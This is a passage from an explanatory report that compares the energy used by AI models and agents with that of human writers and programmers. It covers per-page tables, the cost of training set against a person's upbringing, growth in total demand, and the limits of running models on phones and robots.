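Their main energy comparison is more cautious because it counts only the electricity a writer uses at home. For a 500-word page, which takes a person 100 minutes, they estimate 850 watt-hours for an American and 19.5 watt-hours for Llama 3 with 70 billion stored numbers. The AI figure now looks high, since Bahi gives 2.3 watt-hours for an answer of about 1,000 tokens, which is longer than a 500-word page. However, Bahi's figure also has only one source. The table shows how much more energy the writer uses under each definition.

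| What counts as the writer's energy | Watt-hours per page | Ratio to AI at 19.5 | Ratio to AI at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 watts | 33 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Home electricity, India | 66 | 3.4 | 29 |
| Laptop, 75 watts | 125 | 6.4 | 54 |
| Whole body, 100 watts | 167 | 8.5 | 73 |
| Home electricity, United States | 850 | 44 | 370 |
| All energy use per person, United States | 17,000 | 860 | 7,300 |

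AI uses less energy than the writer in every row, even if only the writer's brain is counted. But the ratio ranges from less than 2 to more than 7,000, so a claim that AI is a certain number of times more efficient than a person means little without a definition of what is counted. The last row also counts fuel, while the AI figures count electricity, and generating electricity takes more energy in fuel than the electricity provides.

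These comparisons cover first drafts, which someone usually has to check. A person with a laptop uses about 175 watts, so one minute of reading takes 2.9 watt-hours, slightly more than Bahi's figure for writing the page. For short texts, checking can easily use more energy than writing.

Agents compare less favorably with people on energy use. An agent's task uses 150 watt-hours, which could run a brain for 7.5 hours, a whole body for an hour and a half, or a body and a laptop for 51 minutes. If a programmer would need two hours for the task, the agent uses less energy than the programmer's body but almost four times as much as the programmer's brain. If the agent succeeded only half the time, each finished task would take twice as much energy, not counting the time spent finding out which attempts had failed. A whole task may also need more than one prompt.

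Computation that uses less energy can make such failures more common. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested agents that stored each of their numbers in 4 bits. This generally reduced the energy used per token, but the agents sometimes needed so many more tokens that each completed task took up to 3.5 times as much energy.

A heavy user's AI agents consume about as much energy as a person does. Hausfather's central estimate is that his use of Claude Code took 3,000 watt-hours on an average day, compared with the roughly 2,400 his body would use.

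### Training and upbringing

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that comparisons should also count the energy used to educate a person. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said in February 2026, citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time (Fortune, 2026). He thinks the fair comparison is the energy used for each answer after training, and that AI has probably caught up on that measure. The figures above support him for short answers that would take a person more than a minute or two.

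A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours:

20 watts × 8,760 hours × 20 years = 3.5 million watt-hours

Grok 4's training run used about 88,000 times as much energy. A whole body running at 100 watts, somewhat more than a real child uses, would need 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and the training run used about 18,000 times that. If each child is counted as using an average American's total energy, the run equals only about 180 upbringings, or perhaps 400 if the fuel burned to generate its electricity is included.

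Altman also included the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. But AI models learn from text that people wrote, so the comparison would have to count that history for both AI and people.

Unlike a person's education, which benefits one brain, a model's training can be reused on any number of servers. Copying a 405-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than six minutes. If a billion people used a model like Grok 4, each person's share of the energy for the final training run would be 310 watt-hours, enough for two agent tasks. According to Ostrovsky, final runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at the three companies Epoch AI examined, so including the earlier experiments would raise each share to at least 1.2 kilowatt-hours. For comparison, 1.2 kilowatt-hours is less than a two-thousandth of the energy a person's brain uses while they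 grow up.

If the energy for the final training run is spread over a trillion short answers, it adds 0.31 watt-hours to each, almost doubling the energy used per answer. OpenAI reported a billion messages a day in December 2024, and at that rate a trillion would take 2.7 years. Over ten trillion answers, training adds 0.03 watt-hours to each. Tomlinson and colleagues included training in their comparison, while Ren and colleagues left it out for both AI and people.

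Training runs are also growing. Epoch AI expects the largest in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At that power, a 100-day run would use 31 to 124 times as much electricity as training Grok 4 did. Shared among a billion users, that is about 10 to 38 kilowatt-hours each, still about 1 percent or less of the energy a brain uses while a person grows up.

### Why total demand still grows

Chat alone needs little power. A billion short answers a day, at 0.34 watt-hours each, use an average of 14 megawatts, less than JUPITER draws when running LINPACK. Agents could need much more. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each requested twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, the load would average 63 gigawatts, about as much as the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026.

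Efficiency gains have not so far reduced AI's total energy use. Hausfather notes that AI chips perform about 150 times as many operations per joule as they did in 2016, and Google reported that the energy used for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year. Yet in the base case that Our World in Data cites, the International Energy Agency expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 155 in 2025.

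In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that AI companies will put further efficiency gains into longer reasoning and more use. That argument depends on demand rising enough as computing gets cheaper, as it has so far but may not always. *Expert Assessment* (2025) adds an indirect effect, in which people spend the time or money AI saves them on other things that use energy.

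*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models the whole economy and finds that AI raises total emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. Emissions can rise even if AI emits less than a person on every task, because people will give it work that nobody would have done before. Rising demand limits how many people can run agents all day, but it doesn't mean that each user needs a supercomputer.

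### Phones and robots

A device that carries its own power can't share its chips among hundreds of users. *AgentStop* (2026) cites tests in which a model with about 2 billion stored numbers ran on an iPhone 14 Pro. Writing 60 to 80 words used about 0.1 percent of the battery, so a full charge would last for about 70,000 words. But the model is tiny, and adjusted for size, the phone uses more than 20 times as much energy per token as the Llama server, probably in large part because it must read the whole model for a single user.

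A phone battery holds about 12 watt-hours. That could run a brain for 36 minutes but an H100 for only about one minute, and an AI agent's task would use a dozen full charges. A phone also has only a few gigabytes of memory, too little for a model that needs several hundred. Phones mostly avoid both limits by sending requests to a data centre. Efficiency on the phone itself matters when there is no connection, or when the user doesn't want private data to leave the phone.

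Robots depend more on energy efficiency. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could run the two-GPU server from the coding test for 43 minutes, even if the robot never moved. It could run a 20-watt brain for 50 hours. The robot can leave slow planning to a data centre, but it needs enough computing on board to keep its balance and avoid people when the connection is slow or fails.
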